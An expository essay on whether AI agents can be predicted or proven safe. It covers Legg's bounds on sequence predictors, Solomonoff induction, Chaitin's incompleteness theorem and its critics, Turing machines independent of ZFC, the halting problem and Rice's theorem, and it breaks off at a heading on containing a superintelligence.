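
The economist Robin Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish, arguing that goldfish don't understand us because they apparently can't understand anything abstract, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about minds in general. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities rather than end at a wall. Vinge partly conceded, replying that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, as Hanson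 (1998) reported in *Singularity*, a mailing list thread. Hanson had already accepted that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally. The weaker claim is compatible with everything the novice knows about Deep Blue.

### Bounds that hold for every agent

Some predictions require no knowledge of the agent's goal or skill. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities, which would work even if a dominant AI could do anything those laws allow. For example, if nothing can travel faster than light, no agent on Earth can affect anything on Mars in less than about three minutes, however intelligent it is.

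Such bounds are only as reliable as the physics behind them. Yampolskiy quotes a further argument from Arbital that weakly supports the limit on speed. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited, it would be even harder to explain why people have seen no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox). Physical bounds also exclude few of the outcomes that an observer would most want to exclude, because almost everything that people fear from one another is physically possible.

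Solved games give much tighter bounds. Someone who knows the optimal strategy for tic-tac-toe can predict before the first move that she will not lose to any opponent. In chess, she can make the same prediction from any position that an endgame tablebase lists as a draw or a win for her, if she can consult the tablebase during play.

She can't predict from this guarantee whether she will win, because that depends on how well the opponent plays and whether it is trying to win. The guarantee also holds only if she plays without a mistake and the opponent has no way to act outside the game.

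## Must a predictor of complex sequences be complex itself?

Legg proved in 2006 that no short program can eventually learn to predict every pattern up to a high level of complexity. An observer who has only the record of an agent's past actions therefore can't count on a short, general-purpose program to find the pattern in every such record. The proofs fall far short of supporting some people's conclusion that a capable AI system must be too complicated to understand, because the patterns that no short program can learn to predict take an enormous amount of computing to produce.

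Legg considers only computable sequences. He uses Kolmogorov complexity (K) as his measure, so a predictor counts as simple if it has a short program, however slowly that program runs.

### Learning to predict

In Legg's sense, a predictor learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors. In symbols, the predictor p learns x₁x₂x₃… if there is some m such that

p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

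Nobody has to know m. A predictor that gets the first billion bits wrong and every later bit right has learned the sequence.

Legg then groups sequences by complexity. The class Cₙ contains every sequence that some program of n bits or fewer can generate. A predictor learns the class if it learns every sequence in it, though it may take far longer to learn some than others.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences (Lemma 3.2). One example is a million coin flips followed by zeros forever. The complexity of this sequence is close to a million bits, because any program for it has to reproduce the flips. But a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it after about 500,000 errors. The same predictor works for any finite number of flips followed by zeros, so there is no limit to the complexity of the sequences it can learn.

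The argument also works without the zeros. A slightly longer program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block forever. It finds the shortest block that fits the record so far and assumes it will keep repeating. Even if the block is a million coin flips, the program doesn't have to contain them, because it can copy them from the record.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

By the diagonal argument, every predictor has a computable sequence on which it is always wrong. Legg's Lemma 3.3 adds that this sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Consider a predictor that looks at the latest bit, finds the previous time that bit occurred, and guesses whatever followed it then. If the bit has not occurred before, or there is no record yet, it guesses 0. Flipping each guess gives the sequence that defeats it:

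| Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 |
| 11011 | 1 | 0 |
| 110110 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101100 | 0 | 1 |

After its first three bits, the sequence repeats 1100 forever, and the predictor never gets a single bit right.

A program for this contrarian sequence needs only the predictor's own program and a short wrapper, which runs the predictor on the bits so far, flips its guess and prints the result. The wrapper is the same for every predictor. If it takes c bits, then

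K(contrarian sequence) ≤ K(p) + c.

Even if the predictor guesses at random, the wrapper can estimate how likely each guess is and print the less likely bit, so the predictor will be right no more than about half the time. Legg notes that the statistician Dawid had already found a similar problem for calibrated forecasts.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the argument to Hilary Putnam's 1963 attack on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam took to be a search for a universal formal method of learning from experience. Putnam required such a method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. He used a diagonal argument to show that no method can meet both requirements.

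### How long a general predictor must be

The lower bound on general predictors (Theorem 4.3) now takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose that p learns every sequence in Cₙ.
2. It doesn't learn its own contrarian sequence, because it gets every bit wrong.
3. The contrarian sequence is therefore not in Cₙ, so its complexity is more than n.
4. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c.
5. So K(p) > n − c.

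If the wrapper takes 200 bits, for example, a predictor with a 10,000-bit program must fail on some sequence that has a program of 10,200 bits or fewer. The predictor that always guesses 0 is consistent with this. It learns some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity, but it fails on 010101…, one of the simplest sequences.

Legg also describes a predictor that nearly meets the bound (Lemma 4.2). It tries out all the programs of n bits or fewer. The difficulty is that some of them print a few bits and then stall, and no general method can tell a stalled program from a slow one, so the predictor might wait forever. Legg's solution is to store a single number in the predictor: h, the number of these programs that go on printing forever. To guess the bit after the first k, the predictor

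1. runs all the programs side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits;
2. discards any of those h whose first k bits don't match the record;
3. guesses the next bit printed by the first program left, in a fixed order, or a fixed bit if none is left.

Suppose there are only three programs. A prints 0000…, B prints 0101…, and C prints 0100 and then stalls, so h is 2. During the first four bits, C may finish before A or B and take its place as one of the two programs the predictor waits for. From the fifth bit on, only A and B can print enough, so the predictor waits for those two. It can then tell from the record which one it is facing. With more programs this takes longer, but there are finitely many, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

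Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, the predictor can store it in n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n, h takes up nearly all of the predictor's length. No short program could calculate h from n, because a predictor that used such a program instead of storing h would be shorter than Theorem 4.3 allows.

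### Single sequences that no short predictor learns

The lower bound does not settle whether any single sequence is hard for every short predictor. Each short predictor fails on some sequence in Cₙ, but another short predictor might learn that sequence. For example, the predictor that looks for repeating blocks will learn the sequence in the table if it is modified to ignore the first few bits.

Legg's Theorem 6.1 shows that for every n, there is a sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits learns, although a program only slightly longer than n bits generates it. Legg constructs this sequence using a meta-predictor that counts the errors of every predictor shorter than n bits and always makes the same prediction as the one with the fewest errors so far. He chooses each term of the sequence to differ from the meta-predictor's prediction, so the predictor with the fewest errors so far is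 wrong at every step.

Suppose one of the short predictors made only 10 errors in total. The leader would then never have more than 10 errors before its next one, so each predictor could be wrong as leader at most 11 times. With N predictors, the sequence would have to end within 11N steps. Because the sequence is infinite, every short predictor must make infinitely many errors. The meta-predictor also needs a stored number, the count of programs shorter than n bits that really are predictors, and this number makes the sequence's complexity about n.

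Infinitely many errors could still be very rare errors. Legg's construction guarantees only about one per N bits, and N may be nearly 2ⁿ. A weighted vote closes this gap. Let the meta-predictor follow the majority, giving each predictor a weight of 1 at the start and halving it at every error. On the contrarian sequence, the vote is wrong every time, so at least half the total weight is halved at each step and the total falls by at least a quarter. A predictor with e errors after k steps has a weight of 2⁻ᵉ, which can't be more than the total, N(3/4)ᵏ. It follows that

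e ≥ 0.41k − log₂N,

so in the long run every short predictor gets at least 41 percent of the bits wrong.

### The hard sequences are very costly to compute

People who cite Legg's lower bound often leave out a qualification from the same paper (Lemma 6.2). Suppose a program generates a sequence and, from some point on, always prints the nth bit within its first 2ⁿ steps. One short predictor learns all such sequences, however complex they are.

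After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of n bits or fewer for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n + 1 bits and whose first n bits match those seen, then predicts bit n + 1 from the output of the shortest one. It doesn't need to store h, because it stops every program at the time limit and so never waits indefinitely for a stalled one.

The correct program joins the list once the record is long enough. After that, a wrong program earlier in the order can mislead the predictor only once, because the next bit rules it out permanently. Only finitely many programs come earlier, so the errors stop. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, uses the limit of one error per wrong program to extend the lemma to a game in which the sequence reacts to the predictor.

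The limit of 2ⁿ steps can be replaced with 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or with any other computable limit that grows with n. If only long predictors can learn a sequence, the number of steps needed to compute it must therefore exceed each such limit infinitely often.

Exceeding just one of these limits doesn't make a sequence hard in this sense. Like every predictor, the short one in Lemma 6.2 has a contrarian sequence. A short program, consisting of the predictor and the wrapper, generates that sequence, but it exceeds the 2ⁿ limit because it must run the predictor before printing each bit. Another short predictor with a looser limit would learn this sequence, though its own contrarian sequence would take even longer to generate.

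Hibbard compares the limit with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. Since 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, the limit exceeds that estimate whenever n is at least 400. Hibbard concludes that it is reasonable to regard Legg's short program as an elegant universal predictor for our universe, though he adds that the physics isn't settled.

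Hibbard also points out that the predictor could not run in our universe. To guess the 200th bit, it may have to run about 2²⁰⁰ programs for 2²⁰⁰ steps each, or 2⁴⁰⁰ steps in all. He leaves open whether some faster predictor could learn everything the universe can generate. Legg thinks it may be reasonable to limit the computing power of both the predictor and the program it predicts, but he expects this to be much harder to analyze. Limiting only the program makes the problem trivial, because the short predictor then always succeeds.

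### One agent, and errors by a given date

Theorem 4.3 applies to a predictor that must work for every sequence in Cₙ, without advance information about which one it will face. It gives no lower bound on the complexity of a predictor for one particular agent. If the agent's behavior is a computable sequence, a predictor barely longer than the shortest program for that sequence can get every bit right by running the program. A much shorter predictor may also learn the sequence, as the example of coin flips followed by zeros shows.

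An observer who has the agent's program and can simulate its surroundings can predict the agent with a short simulator that takes any program as input and runs it. The same simulator works for every agent whose program she has, however complex. Legg's bound doesn't apply to it because his predictors see only the record.

Theorem 6.1 applies to single sequences, but only to those that take an extreme amount of computation to generate. A deterministic AI system on ordinary hardware uses a limited amount of computation to choose each action. If simulating its surroundings takes similarly little computation, its behavior falls under Lemma 6.2, and Legg's short predictor would eventually learn to predict it. Citing Legg's lower bound is therefore not enough to show that a particular AI system is unpredictable.

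A predictor that would eventually learn an agent's behavior may still be wrong about what the agent will do this year. Suppose 0 stands for a harmless action and 1 for a disastrous one, and an agent outputs a trillion zeros, then a single 1, and then zeros forever. The predictor that always guesses 0 learns this sequence with only one error, but that error is failing to predict the disastrous action. If an agent acts a million times and then shuts down, and an observer records the shutdown as zeros, the same predictor learns the agent's behavior even if it was wrong about every action.

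The observer also can't tell from the record whether the predictor has made its last error. Whatever she has seen so far, there is a computable sequence that starts the same way and continues with the opposite of the predictor's next guess. To rule that sequence out, she needs to know something about the agent besides its past behavior.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method whose total number of errors is limited. It treats every program as a hypothesis about the sequence and gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, with programs coded so that the weights add up to at most 1. It drops each program whose output contradicts the sequence so far and predicts by a weighted average of the rest. For example, if the only programs left were a 10-bit one that prints 0 next and a 12-bit one that prints 1, their weights would be in the ratio of 4 to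 1, so the method would give 0 a probability of 80 percent.

Suppose the program generating the sequence has L bits. The probability that the method assigns to all the bits seen so far never falls below 2⁻ᴸ, because the correct program alone contributes that much. This probability is the product of the probabilities the method gave to each of those bits. Whenever the method gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, and this can happen at most L times. So if the correct program has 1,000 bits, the method will make at most 1,000 such errors, however long the sequence runs.

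Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, give a version of this result for sequences that involve chance. They show that the expected error of the predicted probabilities, summed over all time, is at most the length of the shortest description that would have told the learner the correct hypothesis, provided that hypothesis is among those the learner considers. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur.

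Solomonoff's method has a very short description and learns every computable sequence, but it is not a counterexample to Legg's theorem, which covers only predictors that a program can carry out. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method, because calculating its exact weights would require knowing which programs stall. The method also has no computable contrarian sequence, because the wrapper would need a program for the predictor.

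A computer can still approximate the method by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But as Legg and colleagues point out, the learner has no information about how good its current approximation is. The probability it calculates for a whole record never decreases during the computation, so it never moves further from the true value. But the prediction for the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg explains that a later approximation of this ratio may be worse than an earlier one.

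Anyone using the method to make a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor with a contrarian sequence of its own. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also doubts that Solomonoff's method is much use as an ideal for machine learning, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it for some choice of universal machine and time limits.

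### Must a capable AI system be inscrutable?

Legg argued that highly general predictors will be hard for mathematicians to understand and analyze because they are complex, and that their development will eventually have to become mainly experimental. He supported this with a further theorem about what formal systems can prove about such predictors. He extended the argument to reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards how to act, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

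Some people on AI forums go further and take Legg's bound to mean that AI systems will inevitably become harder to interpret as they improve. Others have hoped for an elegant algorithm for intelligence that people could understand and therefore trust. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth asks whether the apparently inscrutable complexity of deep neural networks is unavoidable. He describes the essay as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

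Legg's bound does not show that a capable system must be complex. It applies to predictors that learn every sequence in Cₙ, including those that nothing in our universe could compute. An AI system can be extremely useful, or dangerous, without learning any of those. For sequences that physical processes can generate, Lemma 6.2 provides a short predictor whose only flaw is that it is far too slow.

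A better argument for complexity starts from that slowness. A system that has to answer quickly can't search through all possible programs, so it needs shortcuts and stored facts. If it can give the birthdays of a million unrelated people without looking them up, it must contain millions of bits of information about them. This argument is about what the system has learned. The program that did the learning may still be short, because

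K(trained system) ≤ K(learning program) + K(training data) + a constant

if the training is deterministic, and the training data can be enormous. People might therefore understand completely how a system learns and still have little idea what it has learned.

Even if capable systems must be complex, people may still be able to understand them. K measures the length of a program, not how hard it is to follow. A telephone directory has a high K, but anyone can look up a number in it. Conversely, a program of a few lines can be very hard to understand. One such program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. The Collatz conjecture says that this procedure always reaches 1, and mathematicians spent more than eighty years trying to prove it.

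People can also be sure of something about a program without understanding all of it. For example, if a program prints the double of a whole number, they know the output is even without knowing how the program computed that number.

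## Can a formal system prove facts about programs more complex than itself?

To support his claim that powerful predictors will be hard to analyze, Legg proved a theorem about formal systems. Some programs can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but the theorem implies that ordinary mathematics can't prove that any particular program does. Legg used a method of proof from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who found in the 1970s that a formal system can't prove that any string is more complex than a certain limit. Both theorems apply only to very particular kinds of statement, and a formal system can prove many other facts about programs far more complex than itself.

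### Chaitin's theorem

*Godel's Theorem and Information* (Chaitin, 1982) compares formal systems with programs by treating a system as a program that checks every possible proof and prints what the valid ones prove. The length of this program is roughly proportional to the number of pages a textbook needs to present the system.

Chaitin's theorem covers every formal system that can prove the results of finite calculations and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For each of these systems there is a number L such that the system can't prove

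K(x) > L

for any string x. Only finitely many strings have a complexity of L or less, so the statement is true of all the others.

Suppose, for example, that it takes a program of 10,000 bits to go through a system's proofs and pick out the statements about K. The following search program shows that L = 11,000 is then high enough:

1. Go through the system's proofs, starting with the shortest.
2. Stop at the first proof of a statement of the form K(x) > 11,000.
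3. Print x.

Besides the 10,000 bits, this program only has to contain the number 11,000, which takes fewer than 30 bits. If the program ever printed a string x, then K(x) would be less than 10,030, but the system would have proved that K(x) is more than 11,000.

A consistent system can't make this mistake, because it could also prove that a program of less than 10,030 bits prints x by following the search program's run step by step. The system would then have proved both that K(x) is more than 11,000 and that it is not. So there is no such proof to find, and the search program must run forever.

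Tossing a coin 12,000 times produces a string x that almost certainly has K(x) > 11,000. There are so few programs of 11,000 bits or less that the chance of any of them printing x is below 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹. The system still can't prove that K(x) > 11,000.

### Berry's paradox

Chaitin's search program is a version of a paradox that Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry. The paradox concerns "the first natural number which cannot be named in less than a billion words". That phrase seems to name the number in only 14 words.

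Chaitin made the paradox precise by replacing names with programs. There is a first string that no program under a billion bits can print, but a short program can't find it by calculating K, because no program can calculate K for every string. A short program can instead search for a proof that some string is this complex. If it found one, it would print that string, which no program of its length can do. The program therefore never finds a proof, and the contradiction in Berry's phrase doesn't arise.

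In *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin (1995) recalls telephoning Kurt Gödel in 1974 to tell him about this proof. In 1931, Gödel had used a variant of the liar paradox ("This statement is false") to show that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He told Chaitin, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use." Chaitin said his proof suggested a new view of incompleteness, based on information.

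### Legg's theorem about predictors

Legg uses the same kind of search to look for predictors. For a given n, his program goes through a formal system's proofs until it finds one showing that some program p learns every sequence in Cₙ, the class of sequences that programs of n bits or fewer can generate. It then prints p.

The search program is short, because it needs only a description of the formal system and the number n. But Legg showed that a predictor for all of Cₙ must have complexity greater than n − c, where c is the length of the wrapper that turns a predictor into its contrarian sequence. For example, suppose the search takes 5,000 bits, c is 200 and n is 6,000. If the search succeeded, it would print p, so K(p) would be at most about 5,030. But K(p) must be more than 5,800, so the search can't succeed.

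For this system, the same contradiction arises for every n above roughly 5,230. Legg's Theorem 7.1 states that every formal system has such a threshold, above which it can't prove that any particular program learns all of Cₙ, although infinitely many programs do.

Legg estimates the threshold at "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. He gives no calculation, but the threshold can't be much higher than the length of the search program, so his estimate amounts to claiming that about 1,000 bits are enough to describe a formal system and search its proofs.

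Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but his proof also requires that the system never proves a false statement about what a predictor learns. Consistency is enough for Chaitin's theorem because running a short program exposes any false claim that its output is complex. No finite run can expose a false claim that a predictor p learns a sequence, because however many errors p has made, it might still stop making them. So a consistent system could prove the false statement that some short program learns all of Cₙ, and Legg's search would print that program without any contradiction.

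Legg's conclusion that mathematics can't be used to discover extremely powerful algorithms for prediction or reinforcement learning goes further than the theorem, because somebody could write down a working predictor without being able to prove that it works. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg's short predictor from Lemma 6.2, which, given unlimited time, learns any sequence that a real computer is likely to produce. Legg's proof that it works is about a page long.

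### Facts beyond a system's own complexity

It is tempting to sum up these theorems by saying that a formal system can't prove facts beyond its own complexity. This is false. Consider a small system with one axiom, "The empty string is even", and two rules:

- If a string is even, it stays even when a 0 follows and becomes odd when a 1 follows.
- If a string is odd, it stays odd when a 0 follows and becomes even when a 1 follows.

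Suppose someone tosses a coin 10,000 times and gets 5,012 ones. The system can prove that the string has an even number of ones by starting from the empty string and adding one bit at a time. The string's complexity is almost certainly close to 10,000 bits, while the system fits into a few lines. All the complexity is in the proof, which has 10,000 steps and contains the string itself. A slightly richer system could also prove that a program that contains and prints this string will print an even number of ones.

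Chaitin's argument produces a contradiction only if every simple object lacks the property in question. Evenness, for example, doesn't meet this condition. A program that searches for a proof that some string is even would stop at the first such proof and print the string, which might be 0, and a short program can print 0 without contradiction. The condition does hold for high complexity, which simple strings lack by definition, and for the ability to learn all of Cₙ for large n, which Legg's lower bound implies simple programs lack.

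Many of the properties that people would want to prove about a capable agent can also hold for simple programs. For example, a program that always does nothing never takes an action on the forbidden list. Chaitin's argument therefore doesn't rule out a proof that a complex agent has such a property. It doesn't show that a proof exists either, and undecidability is a separate obstacle.

An agent can have both kinds of property. If n is above the threshold, a system can't prove that an agent both avoids forbidden actions and learns every sequence in Cₙ, because no simple program does both. The system might still prove that the agent avoids forbidden actions, without proving how powerful a predictor the agent is.

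### Replacing a missing proof with an assumption

The predictor that nearly meets Legg's lower bound (Lemma 4.2) stores a number h, which is supposed to be the number of programs of n bits or fewer that go on printing forever. Legg's proof that the predictor works is short and is the same for every n. A formal system with ordinary arithmetic can therefore prove the following for any n and h:

*If exactly h of the programs of n bits or fewer print forever, this predictor learns every sequence in Cₙ.*

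This is a conditional proof, and Theorem 7.1 doesn't rule it out even when n is far above the threshold. If h is correct and someone adds "h is correct" to the system as an axiom, the system can prove that the predictor works. The new axiom contains about n bits of information, so for n = 10,000 an assumption of about 10,000 bits replaces the missing proof. The enlarged system also obeys Theorem 7.1, because the extra axiom makes it longer and raises its threshold above n.

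The original system therefore can't prove that h is correct, since it could then have completed the proof without help. Running the programs doesn't settle whether h is correct either, because a stalled program looks the same as a slow one. If the stored value of h is too high, the predictor will eventually wait forever for a program that has stalled. If it is too low, the predictor may keep proceeding without the slowest programs and never learn their sequences. Someone could describe a list of predictors, one for each possible h, and be certain that one of them works, but would have no way to tell which one to use. For n = 10,000, the list would have about 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ entries.

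Chaitin describes how a small amount of information can also settle which programs halt. Suppose we know that exactly two of three programs will halt. We can run all three in parallel until two have halted, and then we know that the third never will. Similarly, knowing how many programs shorter than N bits halt is enough to determine which ones do, and this number takes only N bits to write down. Knowing which of these programs runs longest before halting would also be enough.

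Axioms of this kind hold as much information as possible for their length, but Chaitin points out that they are useless in practice because deducing anything from them takes far too long. In the three-program example, the second program might halt only after 10¹⁰⁰ years. Anyone relying on a conditional proof has to ask both whether the assumption is true and whether its consequences can be worked out in time.

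### Chaitin's interpretation and its critics

Chaitin (1974) wanted to measure the difficulty of proving a theorem by the number of bits of axioms it requires. In the 1982 paper he expressed this with a metaphor, saying that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. He took incompleteness to be natural and widespread, and suggested that mathematicians should be more willing to adopt new axioms, as physicists adopt new laws, if the axioms are useful and the evidence for them is good. He did not think Gödel's theorem prevented a practical AI system based on formal logic, which he imagined as an intelligent proof checker.

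The metaphor fits some cases very well, such as Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts if coin tosses supply its program. According to a theorem in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), a formal system of complexity K can determine at most K + c bits of Ω, where c is a constant. Proving what the first million bits of Ω are therefore requires about a million bits of axioms. The same notes quote Chaitin's later view that the world of mathematical ideas is infinitely complex, so a finite formal system captures only an "infinitesimal part" of it.

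The dispute is about whether L measures a system's power in general. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) argues that it does not. He builds on Michiel van Lambalgen's 1989 argument that there are infinitely many systems of increasing strength between the standard axioms of arithmetic and those of set theory, all with the same L. Van Lambalgen added that nobody knew how to show that L is higher for set theory than for arithmetic.

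Raatikainen objects to Chaitin's metaphor of weighing axioms. From the single axiom that everything equals itself, anyone can derive n = n for a number n with a million random digits, so a simple axiom can yield complex theorems. Conversely, an enormous list of such equations, taken as axioms, would be extremely complex but would prove less than the single axiom does. He thinks that the metaphor confuses the complexity of a statement with the complexity that the statement attributes to something else.

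Raatikainen also shows how much L depends on the way programs are coded. He measures the complexity of a string by the position, in a numbered list of all programs, of the first program that prints it. Suppose program number 0 searches a system's proofs for a statement of the form K(x) > 0 and prints x. If the search succeeded, x would have a complexity of 0 and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails, and L is 0 for this system. The program has to refer to a list in which it is number 0, but a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. If the system is set theory, L is also 0 for every weaker system.

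L can also be made arbitrarily high. Raatikainen fills the start of the list with programs that obviously do nothing, so even a weak system can prove that the first useful program comes after them. He grants that such lists are bizarre but denies that any way of coding programs is the natural one.

Despite this objection, someone could still choose one list and compare systems on it. Raatikainen argues that the comparison would still be misleading, because of what determines L. To prove that K(x) > L, a system has to rule out each of the programs up to L as a way of printing x. It can deal with programs that halt by following their runs, but some programs run forever and the system can't prove that they do. Raatikainen traces L to the first of these programs on the list. This is slightly too simple, since the system may be able to prove that such a program would print 0 if it ever halted,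 in which case the program doesn't block proofs about other strings. But the basic point holds. If someone extends a very weak system of arithmetic with enough true statements that particular programs never halt, its L will be higher than that of a system strong enough for all of ordinary mathematics, even though the weak system will still prove hardly any ordinary mathematics.

Defenders of Chaitin could reply that L should rise, because the added list contains a lot of information. That would justify L as a measure of one kind of information, but not as a measure of what a system can prove in general. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) supports this distinction. It shows that adding axioms that certain randomly chosen strings are complex, like the string from the 12,000 coin tosses, doesn't help to prove interesting new theorems. But adding every true statement of the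 form K(x) > n would let the system prove every true statement that a particular program never halts. How much each bit of a new axiom adds to what a system can prove therefore depends on what the axiom is about.

The argument over Chaitin's philosophical claims has continued. Torkel Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem*, a guide to the theorem's use and abuse, devotes a chapter to them. In a mailing list message titled *Chaitin*, Raatikainen (2001) wrote that he had exchanged emails with Chaitin about his criticism and found the reply unsatisfying. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, considers a new strategy for vindicating Chaitin, based partly on the 2013 results. None of these writers needs to doubt Chaitin's theorem, which Raatikainen calls interesting but widely misunderstood.

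If Raatikainen is right, people can't use L to judge which agents a formal system can prove facts about. Even if an agent's program is far longer than L and the system can't prove that the program is complex, the system may still be able to prove that the agent avoids forbidden actions.

### A small machine that set theory can't settle

A formal system can easily prove facts about some long programs but cannot prove certain facts about some short ones. The best-studied examples of such short programs are Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. At each step, the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. The state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

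The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are strong enough for almost all of mathematics. Suppose a Turing machine goes through every proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts. But ZFC can't prove that the machine never halts, because it would then prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

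Researchers have competed to find the smallest machine whose halting ZFC can't settle. Yedidia (2015), in *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*, described one with 340,943 states. A year later, in a paper with the same title, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) got this down to 7,910. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records since then, including these:

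| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

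The 7,910-state machine relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that, according to BusyBeaverWiki, has no published proof. The current record machine avoids this weakness by searching directly for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Omitting that axiom doesn't change which machines can be proved to run forever. AI systems helped write formal proofs of the last three records for the proof-checking program Rocq.

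A machine with 215 states and two symbols has 430 rules. Each rule takes about 10 bits, so a complete description of the machine takes about 4,200 bits, or roughly 525 characters of ordinary text. This makes Legg's estimate look plausible, since a few thousand bits are evidently enough for a program that searches every proof in set theory, and a more compact programming language might need fewer. His search program would have to recognize statements about predictors instead of the statement 0 = 1.

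These machines also limit what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver numbers. Tibor Radó defined BB(n) in 1962 as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Anyone who knew BB(215) could settle whether the record machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that would never halt. ZFC therefore can't prove the value of BB(215) or, as Aaronson points out in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, of any later busy beaver number.

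The smallest machine that ZFC can't settle may be much smaller still. It must have at least 6 states, because mathematicians have proved the value of BB(5) by methods that ZFC allows. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough, and a reader of his *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* quotes him as wondering whether the number might be 7, 8 or 9.

People can still be confident that the 215-state machine will never halt. The proof takes one line if they assume that ZFC is consistent, and anyone who trusts proofs in ZFC already assumes at least that. This assumption is far smaller than the n bits that Legg's predictor requires.

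A programmer could connect the machine to an otherwise harmless agent so that the agent does something disastrous if the machine ever halts. ZFC could not prove this agent safe, but ZFC plus the assumption that ZFC is consistent could. If the programmer also added an output filter, a simple outer program that blocks the disastrous action, ZFC alone could prove that the action never gets through.

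## Does undecidability prevent proofs about a particular agent?

Undecidability does not prevent proofs about a particular agent. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in every case, and "Will this program ever do harm?" is such a question. But someone designing a safe agent needs the answer for only one program, and she can choose which one. Undecidability also implies that some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given formal system, but she can avoid those programs.

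### The halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input. His result follows from a diagonal argument. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and does the following:

1. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
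2. If H's answer is yes, loop forever. If it is no, halt.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H answers that it halts, and it halts if H answers that it loops forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

A yes-or-no question about one program on one input is always decidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. Someone still has to find out which, and in some cases a formal system can't prove it. For example, ZFC can't prove whether a particular 215-state Turing machine halts.

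### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs compute. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof turns the halting problem into a question about the property. For example, suppose that a program sets the hourly dose of an insulin pump, and that any dose above 2 units counts as an overdose. Take any program T and input I. Someone who wants to know whether T halts on I can write a pump program that

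1. runs T on I and discards the result;
2. then orders 3 units.

This program orders an overdose exactly if T halts on I. A checker that could tell whether any given pump program ever orders an overdose would therefore solve the halting problem. For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and the checker could settle his conjecture by determining whether the pump program built from this T ever orders an overdose.

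The construction works for other properties too. A program that never outputs anything either has the property or lacks it. If it has the property, step 2 can be any program that lacks it, and vice versa. The combined program behaves like the program in step 2 if T halts, and outputs nothing if T doesn't halt.

If a pump program ever orders an overdose, running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually reveal this. No amount of running a safe program can show that it is safe. A proof might, but not every safe program can have one. If every safe program did, searching for a proof while also running the program to look for an overdose would always settle whether it is safe, which is impossible because the question is undecidable. This argument assumes that the formal system never proves an unsafe program safe.

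Rice's theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written or how it runs. Anyone can count a program's lines, or find out whether it halts within five steps by running it for five steps.

### Containing a superintelligence

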